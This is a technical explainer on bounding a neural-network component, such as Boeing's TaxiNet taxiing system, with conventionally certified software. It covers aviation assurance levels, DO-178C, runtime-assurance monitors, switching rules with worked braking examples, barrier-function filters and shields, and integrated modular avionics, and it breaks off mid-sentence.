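# Bounding a learned component with a certified surrounding software stack

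## What is a certified surrounding stack, and why put one round a learned component?

A certified surrounding stack is conventional software that engineers put around a learned component, which is a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers develop the stack to the standards that regulators accept for critical systems, but they cannot yet show that a large neural network is safe by the methods they use for other critical software. One response is to leave the network unproven and rely on the stack to isolate it, check its output and take over when the output looks dangerous. Most of the theory comes from aviation, where the rules on evidence are old and strict.

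Boeing's experimental TaxiNet shows the problem on a small scale. It steers an aircraft on the ground along the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A hand-written controller turns those estimates into a steering angle. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing system of the same design whose network has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that it keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

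The accident to avoid is a runway excursion, in which the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. According to *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), its many possible causes include a controller malfunction that steers the aircraft away from the centreline and markings that are hidden or hard to see. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet in more than 4,000 flight simulator runs with random weather, time of day and starting position. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline. It had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres and then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

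TaxiNet failed under ordinary conditions. It did badly in dim early-morning light, and it veered off where a second runway crossed the first and interrupted the markings. It was also erratic on cloudless afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture, but this problem disappeared when shadows were switched off in the simulator. Retraining on a wider range of images helped a great deal. The best of the generally retrained versions left the runway in only 0.6% of runs, though it still handled the crossing poorly. These runs included deliberately awkward starts, so 0.6% is not a failure rate for normal service. Still, it amounts to about one departure in 170 half-minute runs, which is far above the failure rates accepted in aviation.

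### How aviation grades failures

In aviation, how much evidence a system needs depends on what happens when it goes wrong. Engineers analyse this in terms of failure conditions. A failure condition is a state, caused by one or more failures or errors, that affects the aircraft, the people in it or others nearby. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and sets a tolerable likelihood for each. Severity also helps determine the development assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E for how rigorously engineers must develop a function and the hardware and software that perform it. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from a mostly French industrial group, note that the system's architecture also affects the level.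 In the simplest case, the severity classes correspond to the DALs as follows.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerable likelihood | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers or cabin crew | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable: at least once in the life of each aircraft | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote: several times in the combined life of a number of aircraft of the type | C |
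| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote: a few times in the life of the whole fleet | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of the whole fleet | A |

For catastrophic failure conditions, engineers usually translate "extremely improbable" into one occurrence in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Regulators began with a target of no more than one catastrophic accident from system failures in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the next step is to assume a large aircraft has about 100 different failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, a European advisory text, divides the target equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.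 The billion-hour figure therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and it rests on the round assumption of 100 conditions. Designers must also assume that any single element can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and no such failure may be catastrophic.

All this applies to taxiing as well as flight. A runway excursion is not necessarily catastrophic, and the FAA has a separate policy statement on classifying the failures that lead to one. A slow roll onto the grass would presumably be classified as much less severe than an excursion at high speed.

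Engineers can measure how often a hydraulic pump wears out, but a programming error is present from the start and produces the same wrong result whenever the triggering input arrives. Aviation therefore assigns software no failure rate. In *AFE 87 Final Report*, which records a joint project of Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and others, Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) explain that safety assessors treat software's contribution to a hazard qualitatively. They assume that development at the right DAL gives enough confidence that no design error will contribute to the hazard. This approach depends on the development process, which for software is usually the one in DO-178C.

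### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C is an industry standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011. Europe has an identical standard, ED-12C. Both set objectives for planning, developing and verifying software, and the software's level determines which objectives apply.

TaxiNet's hand-written controller shows how the main ones work. Suppose a written requirement limits the steering angle above a certain ground speed. A programmer writes code for it and records a link between the two, so that a reviewer can trace the requirement to the code or the code to the requirement, which is called traceability. A tester then writes tests from the requirement, without reference to the code, and runs them while a tool measures structural coverage, meaning which parts of the program the tests exercise. If some branch of the code never runs, someone has to explain why. A test or a requirement may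 be missing, or the branch may do something nobody asked for.

Much of the work addresses that last possibility. DO-178C calls for verification to show that the software does what its requirements state and to provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, says more briefly that software must implement its requirements "and nothing else".

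The demand weakens at the lower levels. Cofer (2023) points out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that at level D, engineers can treat software largely as a black box and test it against its requirements, without evidence about unintended functions. He sees room there for early use of neural networks, and at higher levels for small networks that take a handful of numerical inputs with known ranges. The difficulty is with large networks whose errors matter, and a network that steers from camera images is large.

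### Why this evidence does not carry over to a neural network

TaxiNet has a clear requirement for the aircraft, the 1.5 metres, but nobody can write down how the pixels of an image should determine the distance to the centreline. Redman and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask what the specification is for recognising a pedestrian. In practice the training images take the place of a specification. According to the report, they are an inadequate substitute because they may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that they represent the inputs the network will receive.

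Traceability fails next, because an engineer can print out every weight in the network but can't trace any single one to a particular requirement. The code that runs the network doesn't help, since it only multiplies, adds and passes results to the next layer, whatever the network is for.

Structural coverage fails in a more misleading way, because the result looks excellent. The program performs much the same operations on every image, so a few images will exercise nearly all of it. Cofer notes that full coverage of a neural network is too easy to reach and reveals neither unintended behaviour nor gaps in the requirements or the data. When Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet, they kept the number of training images and the training settings the same but changed which images they used. The code that runs the network would presumably be identical before and after, and so would its coverage.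 Yet one set of weights took the aircraft off the runway in 9.1% of runs and another in 0.6%. The difference came from the training data, which structural coverage does not measure.

Mathematical proof might fill the gap, and sometimes does for small networks. The Reluplex method has proved properties of collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Redman and colleagues contrast these with a network for reading handwritten digits, a beginner's exercise, which may contain 630,016 of the units that make such proofs hard. Later tools were at least hundreds of times faster, but Cofer still judged in 2023 that complex networks could not meet the objectives he set out for the higher levels.

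DO-178C is still relevant. Redman and colleagues call the existing guidance necessary but insufficient, and Delseny and colleagues largely agree. They say the standards date from a time when machine learning was less mature and promising, and do not cover activities such as collecting data or training a model. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, are still adapting established safety principles to machine learning and do not plan to replace the existing standards.

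Redundancy lets aircraft survive broken hardware, but it does not protect against a neural network's own mistakes. Three computers that run the same network will survive the loss of one computer, but they will all make the same mistake about the same shadow at the same moment. This kind of redundancy was acceptable for ordinary software because the development process had already dealt with design errors. That assumption does not hold for a neural network, so the network needs a different kind of system beside it.

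### The platform and the monitor

The phrase "certified stack" can refer to two layers of software that do different jobs.

One part of the surrounding stack is the platform beneath the learned component, which comprises the processor, the operating system and the partitioning. Partitioning separates programs on shared hardware so that none can corrupt another's memory or take its processing time. A well-assured platform gives good grounds for believing that the weights in memory are the ones training produced, the arithmetic is right, and each answer arrives on time. Conventional methods suit this work. In the draft industry process that Cofer outlines, engineers implement the trained model by traditional means and then show that the implementation preserves the model's properties.

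A certified stack also preserves the learned component's bad properties, so assurance of the platform does not establish that the component's outputs are safe. Fremont and colleagues went back to the failing runs they had found, removed the network, and fed the controller the aircraft's true position and heading. Every run then met the requirement, which showed that the controller was sound and the network's estimates were wrong. The failures also varied in a regular way with light, shadow and runway markings, as one would expect from a badly trained network but not from corrupted memory or late answers. On a flawless platform, the same network would have made the same mistakes and the aircraft would still have left the runway.

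The other layer consists of a monitor, which determines whether the system may act on those outputs, and a fallback, which takes control when the monitor rejects one. For a taxiing aircraft, the monitor might compare the camera's estimate with one from satellite navigation, and the fallback might slow or stop the aircraft. Collins Aerospace has demonstrated an arrangement of this kind. Engineers write both parts by hand against explicit requirements, so, as Redman and colleagues observe, they can develop both to DO-178C in the normal way.

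The monitor needs a sound platform. It would be of little use if a fault in the network's program could overwrite its memory, or if the network could send commands to the steering without passing through it. Redman and colleagues therefore want the monitor and fallback to have sensors, power, interfaces and computing resources that the network cannot disturb. A certified operating system for a neural network provides the conditions for a monitor, but someone still has to build the monitor.

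### What "certified" means

Aviation authorities certify aircraft, engines and propellers, and approve software as part of them rather than certifying it separately. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as a way to show compliance for the software aspects of type certification, which approves a design, and of technical standard order authorisation, which covers individual pieces of equipment. An applicant may propose another route. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) allows the same in Europe, provided that the alternative ensures equivalent safety.

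A supplier that advertises a "DO-178C certified" operating system can mean at most that the right kind of evidence exists and that an authority has accepted it in an earlier product. The FAA lets an applicant reuse approved software unchanged, but the applicant must first examine its service history and check that its level is high enough for the new installation. "Certified stack" is best read as shorthand for software whose evidence an authority would accept when approving a particular aircraft.

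The authority's decision therefore covers the whole aircraft, including the neural network. Someone has to argue that the aircraft is safe even though the usual evidence for the network is missing. Can that argument rely on the surrounding software alone?

Cofer argues that, at least in principle, the surrounding architecture can stop any surprises that remain in the network from affecting safety. Redman and colleagues report on a project that concluded, more guardedly, that a monitor with a backup could maintain adequate safety if it detects and intercepts bad behaviour quickly enough.

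According to the same report, an independent monitor of this sort works only where ordinary avionics, with ordinary inputs and outputs, could perform the function anyway and the learned component just performs it better. Much of the industry's interest in machine learning is in functions that conventional software cannot perform at all. For those functions, it is unclear what a conventional monitor would compare the network's output with, and Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. TaxiNet is fairly easy to monitor and back up because satellite navigation provides a second estimate of the aircraft's position, and an aircraft on the ground, unlike one in flight, can usually stop.

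## How does the stack keep an untrusted component within safe limits?

An aircraft on the ground can stop, but it needs room. If the monitor triggers the brakes only when a wheel reaches the runway edge, the aircraft will still run onto the grass. If it triggers them at every small deviation, the neural network will rarely be in control, so there is little point in having it. Engineers therefore look for the last moment at which the fallback can take over and still succeed.

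### From Simplex to an aviation standard

Most of these designs descend from the Simplex architecture. According to *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, Seto and colleagues proposed the name in 1998, and the computer scientist Lui Sha used it in an aerospace setting in 2001. Sha's idea was to use "simplicity to control complexity" by having a simple controller that engineers can verify protect a high-performance one that they cannot. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, argues that the idea applies well beyond control systems, as a general way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

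In a simple case, a fast, complicated program sorts a list, and a short checker confirms that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow program with a proof of correctness sorts the original list again. The final list is right whatever mistakes the fast program makes. A moving vehicle is harder to protect because it cannot go back and try again. Its monitor has to check each action, including where it could lead, before the action takes effect.

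Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory applied the term "run time assurance" to this framework in 2013. In 2017, the standards body ASTM International turned the framework into a standard, F3269, for bounding the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), omits "flight" and "unmanned" from its title. Its drafters still had unmanned aircraft in mind, but say it may also suit some aspects of crewed aircraft. ASTM still listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026.

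F3269 calls the learned component the "complex function" and the fallback the "recovery function". It sets out the parts an applicant needs and the requirements on each, but leaves the choice of algorithm to the designer.

### One control cycle

For example, a learned controller in a road vehicle might choose the acceleration ten times a second. In each cycle, the parts of the F3269 architecture do the following.

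1. The input manager collects the speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle from the sensors. It discards values that are stale, impossible or inconsistent with each other, and passes on the rest as data that the monitor and fallback may rely on.
2. The learned controller reads its own inputs, which can include camera images that nobody has checked, and proposes an acceleration.
3. The fallback prepares its own command, which here is always to brake hard.
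4. The monitor uses the checked speed and distance to decide whether the learned controller may have control for the next tenth of a second.
5. The switch sends one of the two commands to the motor and brakes, and blocks the other.

The no-bypass condition means that the learned controller can affect the vehicle only through the switch. A malformed command from the controller could still disrupt the program in the stack that reads it. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a draft of the second edition in which the controller's output went straight to both the monitor and the switch. The working group was discussing whether to send it first through the input manager, which would check the command without altering it. Some designs avoid part of this problem because their monitor tracks only the vehicle's behaviour, not the controller's output.

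The fallback can be much less capable than the component it replaces. In the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), for example, the untrusted component is the human pilot, and the fallback rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. That manoeuvre cannot complete a mission, but it gets the aircraft away from the ground.

### The recoverable set and the switching rule

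*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that are acceptable at this moment from states that are safe. Its example is a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The state is acceptable because the car has not hit anything yet, but it is not safe because no driver or computer can now prevent the crash.

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. Every state in the set is acceptable, and if the fallback takes control in any of them, the system stays in the set from then on. This second property is called forward invariance. The set depends on both the fallback and the vehicle, so better brakes make it larger.

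A vehicle with speed v and braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. When it approaches a stationary obstacle, the recoverable set is therefore exactly the combinations of speed and gap in which the gap is at least v²/(2b).

Few systems are so simple. Engineers may be unable to calculate the whole set for an aircraft, whose state includes its position, speed, attitude and rates of turn. They can instead calculate a smaller region in advance and accept that the fallback will sometimes take over sooner than necessary. Or they can have the monitor simulate the fallback's manoeuvre during operation, as Auto GCAS does when it compares a projected pull-up with a map of the terrain. A simulation covers only a limited time, so it has to end in a state that the system can maintain indefinitely. A car could stop in a safe place, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so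 its designers might choose a holding circle clear of obstacles.

Hobbs and colleagues find that simulation works better for complicated systems and changing surroundings, though its predictions become less accurate as they reach further ahead. With simulation, engineers also need not prove that the fallback always finds a safe manoeuvre, because the monitor can check each plan as it arrives and keep the last one that passed. If the fallback then fails to find a new plan, the system carries out the stored one. A neural network can even propose the recovery manoeuvres, provided that the monitor's check is sound.

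The switching rule lets the learned component keep control only if the fallback could still recover the system after the component's worst possible action over the next cycle. Formally, let R be the recoverable set, and let Reach(s, T) be all the states the system could enter within time T from its current state s, under any commands the actuators can carry out. The learned component may continue for a cycle of length T only if every state in Reach(s, T) lies in R.

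*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a framework for programming robots, uses a version of this rule that looks two cycles ahead. The monitor and the fallback each run once per cycle, but not necessarily at the same instant. The fallback might therefore act almost a full cycle after the monitor triggers it, and the second cycle of look-ahead covers that delay.

In the main algorithm of Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial, the monitor predicts the result of the command the learned component has proposed, and accepts the command if the next state is recoverable. This is less conservative than assuming the worst possible command, so a learned component that proposes cautious commands can keep control for longer. However, the monitor must read the proposed command and predict its effect correctly, whereas a worst-case monitor needs only the limits on what the component can command.

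### Why the rule amounts to a guarantee

The proof is by induction. It shows that the system starts in the recoverable set and that each cycle leaves it there.

The first part is usually easy to arrange, for example by starting the vehicle at rest with a clear space ahead. For the second part, suppose the vehicle is in the recoverable set at the beginning of some cycle. Under the switching rule, the monitor lets the learned component continue only if even the worst action would leave the vehicle recoverable throughout the cycle. Otherwise, the fallback takes over from a recoverable state and, by definition, keeps the vehicle in the set. Either way, the vehicle is in the recoverable set when the next cycle begins, and the same reasoning applies. No recoverable state is a collision, so the vehicle never collides.

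Desai and colleagues treat the learned component as a black box. Their proof requires knowing only the full range of actions the component can output, not how it works, how engineers trained it or how often it is wrong. This is the main attraction of runtime assurance, because the difficulty of the proof depends on the vehicle and the fallback and does not grow with the size of the network.

Desai and colleagues prove the result for their two-cycle rule under certain conditions. The monitor, the learned controller and the fallback must each run at least once per cycle. The fallback must never take the system out of the recoverable set. It may hand back control only from an inner region where the system would remain recoverable for two cycles whatever the learned controller did. They also require the fallback to return the system to that region eventually, although the safety proof does not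 use this condition. Without it, a vehicle could stay safe by remaining at the side of the road indefinitely.

### A braking example

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The learned controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the fallback brakes at 6 m/s², and each cycle lasts 0.1 s. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates at its limit for the whole cycle, because this covers the most distance and leaves the vehicle at its highest speed.

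During that cycle the vehicle travels 15 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.51 m and reaches 15.2 m/s. The fallback then needs 15.2²/(2 × 6) = 19.25 m to stop. The learned controller may therefore continue only if the gap is at least 1.51 + 19.25 = 20.8 m. In general, for speed v, greatest acceleration a, braking b and cycle time T, the rule is:

gap ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b

Suppose the gap is 21 m. The check passes, and the learned controller wrongly accelerates as hard as it can. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 19.49 m and the speed is 15.2 m/s. At that speed the rule requires 21.3 m, so the monitor blocks further acceleration and the fallback controller brakes. The vehicle stops about 24 cm from the obstacle.

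The same formula appears in work on self-driving cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules, one of which sets the distance a car must keep from the car in front. Hasuo (2022) states and proves this rule in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, and it reduces to the formula above when the car in front is stationary. RSS uses a response time instead of the cycle time. The proof allows the car to behave arbitrarily during the response time, just as the switching rule allows a learned controller to behave arbitrarily during a cycle. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a formal verification of the RSS distance rules, including one for cars approaching each other in the same lane.

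The required gap depends heavily on the parameters. Hasuo gives example values of 0.3 s for the response time and 4 m/s² for braking, with the same acceleration of 2 m/s². At 15 m/s, these values increase the required gap from 20.8 m to 35 m. Most of the increase comes from the braking figure, which represents comfortable rather than emergency braking.

The switching rule also affects the threshold, though less. Desai and colleagues' two-cycle look-ahead would raise it from 20.8 m to 22.8 m. If the monitor tested the proposed command instead of the worst one, a learned controller that was coasting could continue down to 20.25 m, and one that was already braking fully, as the fallback would, could continue down to 18.75 m.

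The example so far has had no sensor error. If the sensors could overestimate the gap by up to 2 m, the monitor must subtract 2 m from the measured gap before applying the rule. The smallest acceptable reading is then 22.8 m.

Sensor range also limits where the system can operate. If fog prevents the sensors from seeing beyond 15 m, no reading can satisfy the rule at 15 m/s. With the same 2 m error, the rule allows a speed of at most about 11.7 m/s. Nagarajan and colleagues describe this kind of analysis as finding the system's coverage. At each operating point, the designer needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour in time and a fallback that can handle it. Where either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid operation there.

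Larger margins protect against more errors, but they also cause more unnecessary interventions. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing collisions third. To find out how late the system could act, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on those flights, the designers accepted an automatic pull-up only when the pilot had less than 1.5 seconds left to act. One pilot warned that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

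### What happens when an assumption fails

Suppose it rains and the tyres can now slow the vehicle at only 3 m/s², but the monitor still applies the rule for 6 m/s². At a gap of 20.8 m, the monitor lets the learned controller continue, and the controller again accelerates for one cycle. The fallback then has 19.25 m to stop from 15.2 m/s. At half the expected deceleration, the brakes remove only half of the kinetic energy over that distance, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 10.7 m/s, or 39 km/h.

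No part of the software malfunctioned. The sensors were accurate, the monitor applied its rule correctly, and the fallback braked as hard as it could. The 2 m margin for position error would have lowered the impact speed only to 10.2 m/s. On this road the rule should have required a gap of 40 m.

The table shows what happens when each main assumption is false and the others hold. In every row, the vehicle starts at the smallest gap the monitor accepts, and the learned controller accelerates until the fallback takes over. The second row uses the rule with the 2 m margin, and the other rows assume an exact position.

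| Assumption | In the braking example | Result when it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model of the vehicle is accurate | The brakes provide 6 m/s² | At 3 m/s², impact at 10.7 m/s |
| Sensor errors stay within the stated limit | The measured gap is at most 2 m too long | With an error of 5 m, impact at 6 m/s |
| The monitor and fallback run on time | The fallback can take over after 0.1 s | With a delay of 0.5 s, impact at 10 m/s |
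| The fallback works | The brakes respond | With no brakes, impact at 15.2 m/s |

The induction also relies on the no-bypass condition, the limit to the learned controller's acceleration, and assumptions about the surroundings. The obstacle in the example stays still, and Hasuo's proof explicitly excludes events such as a comet striking the car in front and stopping it instantly. In their drone case study, Desai and colleagues assumed that all obstacles were stationary and known in advance, that there was no wind, and that the software estimating the drone's position and speed was accurate within known bounds.

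Whichever controller is in charge, the monitor must have time to switch and the fallback must have time to react before the system becomes unsafe. This is easy to overlook because a diagram of the stack does not show timing. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) treats timing as a requirement in its own right and describes automated methods for checking that the monitor samples often enough. F3269 has a section on the order and timing of events, and an appendix with a worked example of a timing requirement.

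Designers can deal with the wet road in several ways. They could always assume braking of 3 m/s², but then the vehicle would need 40 m at 15 m/s even on a dry road. They could restrict the operating domain to dry roads, but then something must detect when the road is wet. Or the stack could estimate the grip while the vehicle is moving, but then the guarantee would depend on that estimate.

Control theorists handle smaller deviations by adding an unknown disturbance to the model and requiring the rule to hold for every disturbance up to a stated size. Larger changes may need a separate check. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) extend Simplex to physical failures that alter how the vehicle responds. They add a fallback designed to tolerate faults and an uncertainty monitor that can trigger the switch even when the usual rule based on the vehicle's state would not. They claim that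 this handles a class of software and physical failures, so the designer still has to specify which failures are in that class.

A proof applies to a model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that formal verification depends on models, specifications and assumptions that engineers fix at design time, although they cannot fully anticipate the surroundings in which the system will operate. The paper says that test data can help calibrate monitors but does not turn an empirical threshold into a formal guarantee. If engineers got the figure of 6 m/s² from a hundred dry braking tests, the induction does not account for anything those tests missed.

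### Switches, filters and shields

A switch is the simplest way to enforce the rule and often the easiest to verify. Engineers can design and thoroughly test the fallback manoeuvre in advance, and the people on board can learn to recognise it. Hobbs and colleagues describe Simplex as a near-term route to certification because work on certification criteria for this type of design had already led to the first edition of F3269.

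The main drawback is that the switch is abrupt. In the braking example, the vehicle goes from full acceleration to full braking in a single step. If the monitor returns control as soon as the rule allows, the learned controller may accelerate again at once, and the vehicle will lurch between acceleration and braking. This rapid alternation, called chatter, wears out the brakes and upsets passengers. A latched switch avoids it by keeping the fallback in control until the system meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

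Switches also become harder to design when there are several dangers, each with its own fallback. For example, an aircraft might be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. A modular system would probably avoid the ground first and cross the boundary as a result. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but would take more time and money to develop.

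A safety filter changes an unsafe command to a nearby safe one and does not hand over control. Filters usually rely on a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive inside the chosen safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The method applies to systems whose motion has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, u is the command, f describes how the system moves without a command, and g describes what the command adds. The filter accepts a command only if it satisfies this condition:

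∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which h changes under the command u. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The condition therefore allows h to fall quickly well inside the region, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero at the edge, so the system cannot cross it. This works only if every state in the region has at least one available command that satisfies the condition. Finding a large region with that property is the hard part, as it is for a recoverable set.

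The filter then solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle:

minimise ‖u − u_L‖², subject to the barrier condition and the actuator limits

Here u_L is the learned component's command. If u_L already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted command. Because the condition is linear in u, finding that command is a quadratic program, a standard kind of problem that computers can solve quickly.

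In the braking example, a suitable function is h = d − v²/12, where d is the gap. This is the distance that would remain if the fallback braked immediately. If α(h) = kh for some constant k, the condition becomes a limit on the acceleration:

u ≤ 6kh/v − 6

The filter sends the brakes and motor the lower of the learned controller's command and this limit. With k = 1 per second and a speed of 15 m/s, the filter does not interfere while the gap is at least 38.75 m. It requires braking of at least 2 m/s² at 28.75 m, at least 4 m/s² at 23.75 m, and the full 6 m/s² at 18.75 m. With k = 10, it does not interfere until the gap is 20.75 m, almost the same point as the switch, and then requires full braking within two metres. A designer can therefore lower k to make the filter intervene earlier and more gently. The condition assumes that the command changes continuously, so a filter that updates ten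 times a second also needs a small margin.

Filters suit systems where the monitor will intervene often and a smooth response matters. The Robotarium at Georgia Tech lets people anywhere submit code to control a group of small robots. The laboratory can't verify every program, so a barrier filter adjusts the robots' commands just enough to prevent collisions. These robots move in simple ways, so the safe region is easy to calculate. For a more complicated machine, a filter needs a model of the right mathematical form and more computing power than a switch. Hobbs and colleagues advise including a backup controller in case the filter's optimisation finds no permitted command.

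Both methods work best when safety depends only on the present state, but some rules also depend on what has already happened. For example, an aircraft may cross a holding line only after the control tower has cleared it, and its position and speed do not show whether it has been cleared. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "until" and "next".

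A shield enforces a rule of this kind. Software first translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine whose state records the relevant history. The automaton for the holding line has one state for "not cleared" and another for "cleared". The shield combines the automaton's state with the aircraft's and works out which combinations still allow the aircraft to obey the rule. It then blocks any action that leads to a different combination. Like the car two feet from the wall, an aircraft without clearance that is moving too fast to stop before the line can no longer obey the rule, even though it has not yet crossed.

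*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) applies the idea to physical systems. At each step, its algorithm simulates a suggested sequence of future commands from the combined state. If the sequence ends in a region where the backup controller can keep satisfying the rule, the algorithm stores it as a way back. When a later suggestion fails this test, the system carries out the stored sequence, then switches to the backup controller. The paper proves that a system with predictable dynamics always stays safe if it starts in the right region, and extends the method to uncertain dynamics.

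Researchers also use "shield" for a monitor that protects a system during reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and error. An alternative is to penalise unsafe actions during training, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that penalties do not guarantee safety in operation. Shields are the natural choice for rules about permissions, sequences or a limited number of distinct situations. They are harder to build when the history matters and the surroundings are also complicated, because the number of combinations the software must consider grows quickly.

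## How does this compare with the way avionics builds a safety case from parts?

A vehicle stops in time only if its sensors, brakes, computer and monitor all work as required, and these parts often come from different suppliers. Avionics engineers faced this problem long before anyone proposed putting a neural network on an aircraft. They assess each part separately, then use the parts' properties to argue that the whole system is safe, a method they call composition. The stack surrounding a learned component uses many of the same methods, but it has to work with a component whose properties nobody can establish.

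### Several functions on one computer

In older airliners, each function, such as the autopilot or the flight management system, has its own computer. A fault in one computer has few ways to spread to another, so engineers can argue the safety of each function more or less separately. This federated arrangement duplicates a lot of hardware and limits how closely the functions can work together. Integrated modular avionics (IMA) runs several functions on one shared computer. This removes the physical separation, and a single computer failure can disable several functions at once.

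Partitioning has to replace that separation. Under ARINC 653, the standard interface between avionics applications and their operating system, each application has its own region of memory and fixed time slots in a repeating schedule. An application that gets stuck in a loop wastes only its own slots. According to EASA's *Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), the isolation should be equivalent to that of separate computers and should hold even when hardware fails or a program contains design errors.

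In 2005, RTCA published DO-297, a procedure for approving such systems in stages. The FAA's draft advisory circular *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* identifies what is specific to IMA in its first four tasks. In outline, the tasks divide the work as follows.

1. The platform supplier develops the shared services, including partitioning, and documents them for users.
2. Each application supplier states what resources its application needs and verifies that the application respects the platform's usage domain.
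3. The integrator verifies that all the applications together respect the usage domain and that the platform's configuration gives each one the resources it requested.
4. The aircraft manufacturer installs the system, much as it would any other.

DO-297's remaining tasks cover changes and reuse.

The usage domain is an exhaustive list of the conditions under which the platform keeps its documented properties. It is in effect one side of a contract, because the platform supplier's evidence holds only for users who keep to the list. An authority can give credit for the evidence at each stage, so later stages need not repeat it. DO-297 provides for letters that accept an individual part, but EASA considers them unworkable under its rules because it can approve only an aircraft design, a change to one, or a piece of authorised equipment.

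Even when every stage succeeds, the system may not behave as intended once independently developed applications run on it together. Both authorities list the lack of assurance on this point among their concerns about IMA. Multicore processors make that assurance harder to provide. *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* points out that DO-297 predates their use in avionics, and that applications on them run simultaneously and compete for shared memory.

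### Credit for reused software

The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) deals with a narrower problem. Before this advisory circular, a company that sold the same software, such as an operating system, to several avionics makers could resubmit its evidence and repeat the work for each system, or trace the evidence back through an earlier approval. No procedure existed for carrying accepted evidence directly from one company's project to another's.

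Under the circular, the developer states three things for each objective of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C: whether it seeks full, partial or no credit, what it assumes about how customers will use the software, and what work it leaves to them. For example, the operating system's developer might assume that customers will keep the same compiler and settings. A customer who changes them loses the credit for every objective that depended on them.

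The FAA still expects a customer who meets all the assumptions to analyse timing, memory use and the flow of data between components, and to test the software on the computer that will fly. It warns that a reusable component is unlikely to satisfy every objective by itself. It writes the acceptance letter only after approving a product that contains the component, and acceptance on one project does not guarantee acceptance on the next. The circular is still active in the United States, but EASA rules out this route too, because it relies on acceptance letters.

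The scheme is of limited help for a learned component. A supplier could use it for the conventional program that runs a neural network. But the scheme only lets one project reuse evidence from another, so if nobody could justify the network's behaviour on the first aircraft, that justification will still be missing on the second.

### Why approval stayed with the whole aircraft

Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, asked in *Modular Certification* (2001) whether an authority could approve a function and the rest of the aircraft separately and then combine the results. The paper predates DO-297 and the FAA's circular on reuse. The idea looked promising because engineers already built aircraft from parts with defined interfaces and informally reused the arguments for those parts. But he found that interfaces describe normal operation, while much of certification concerns what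 happens when something breaks.

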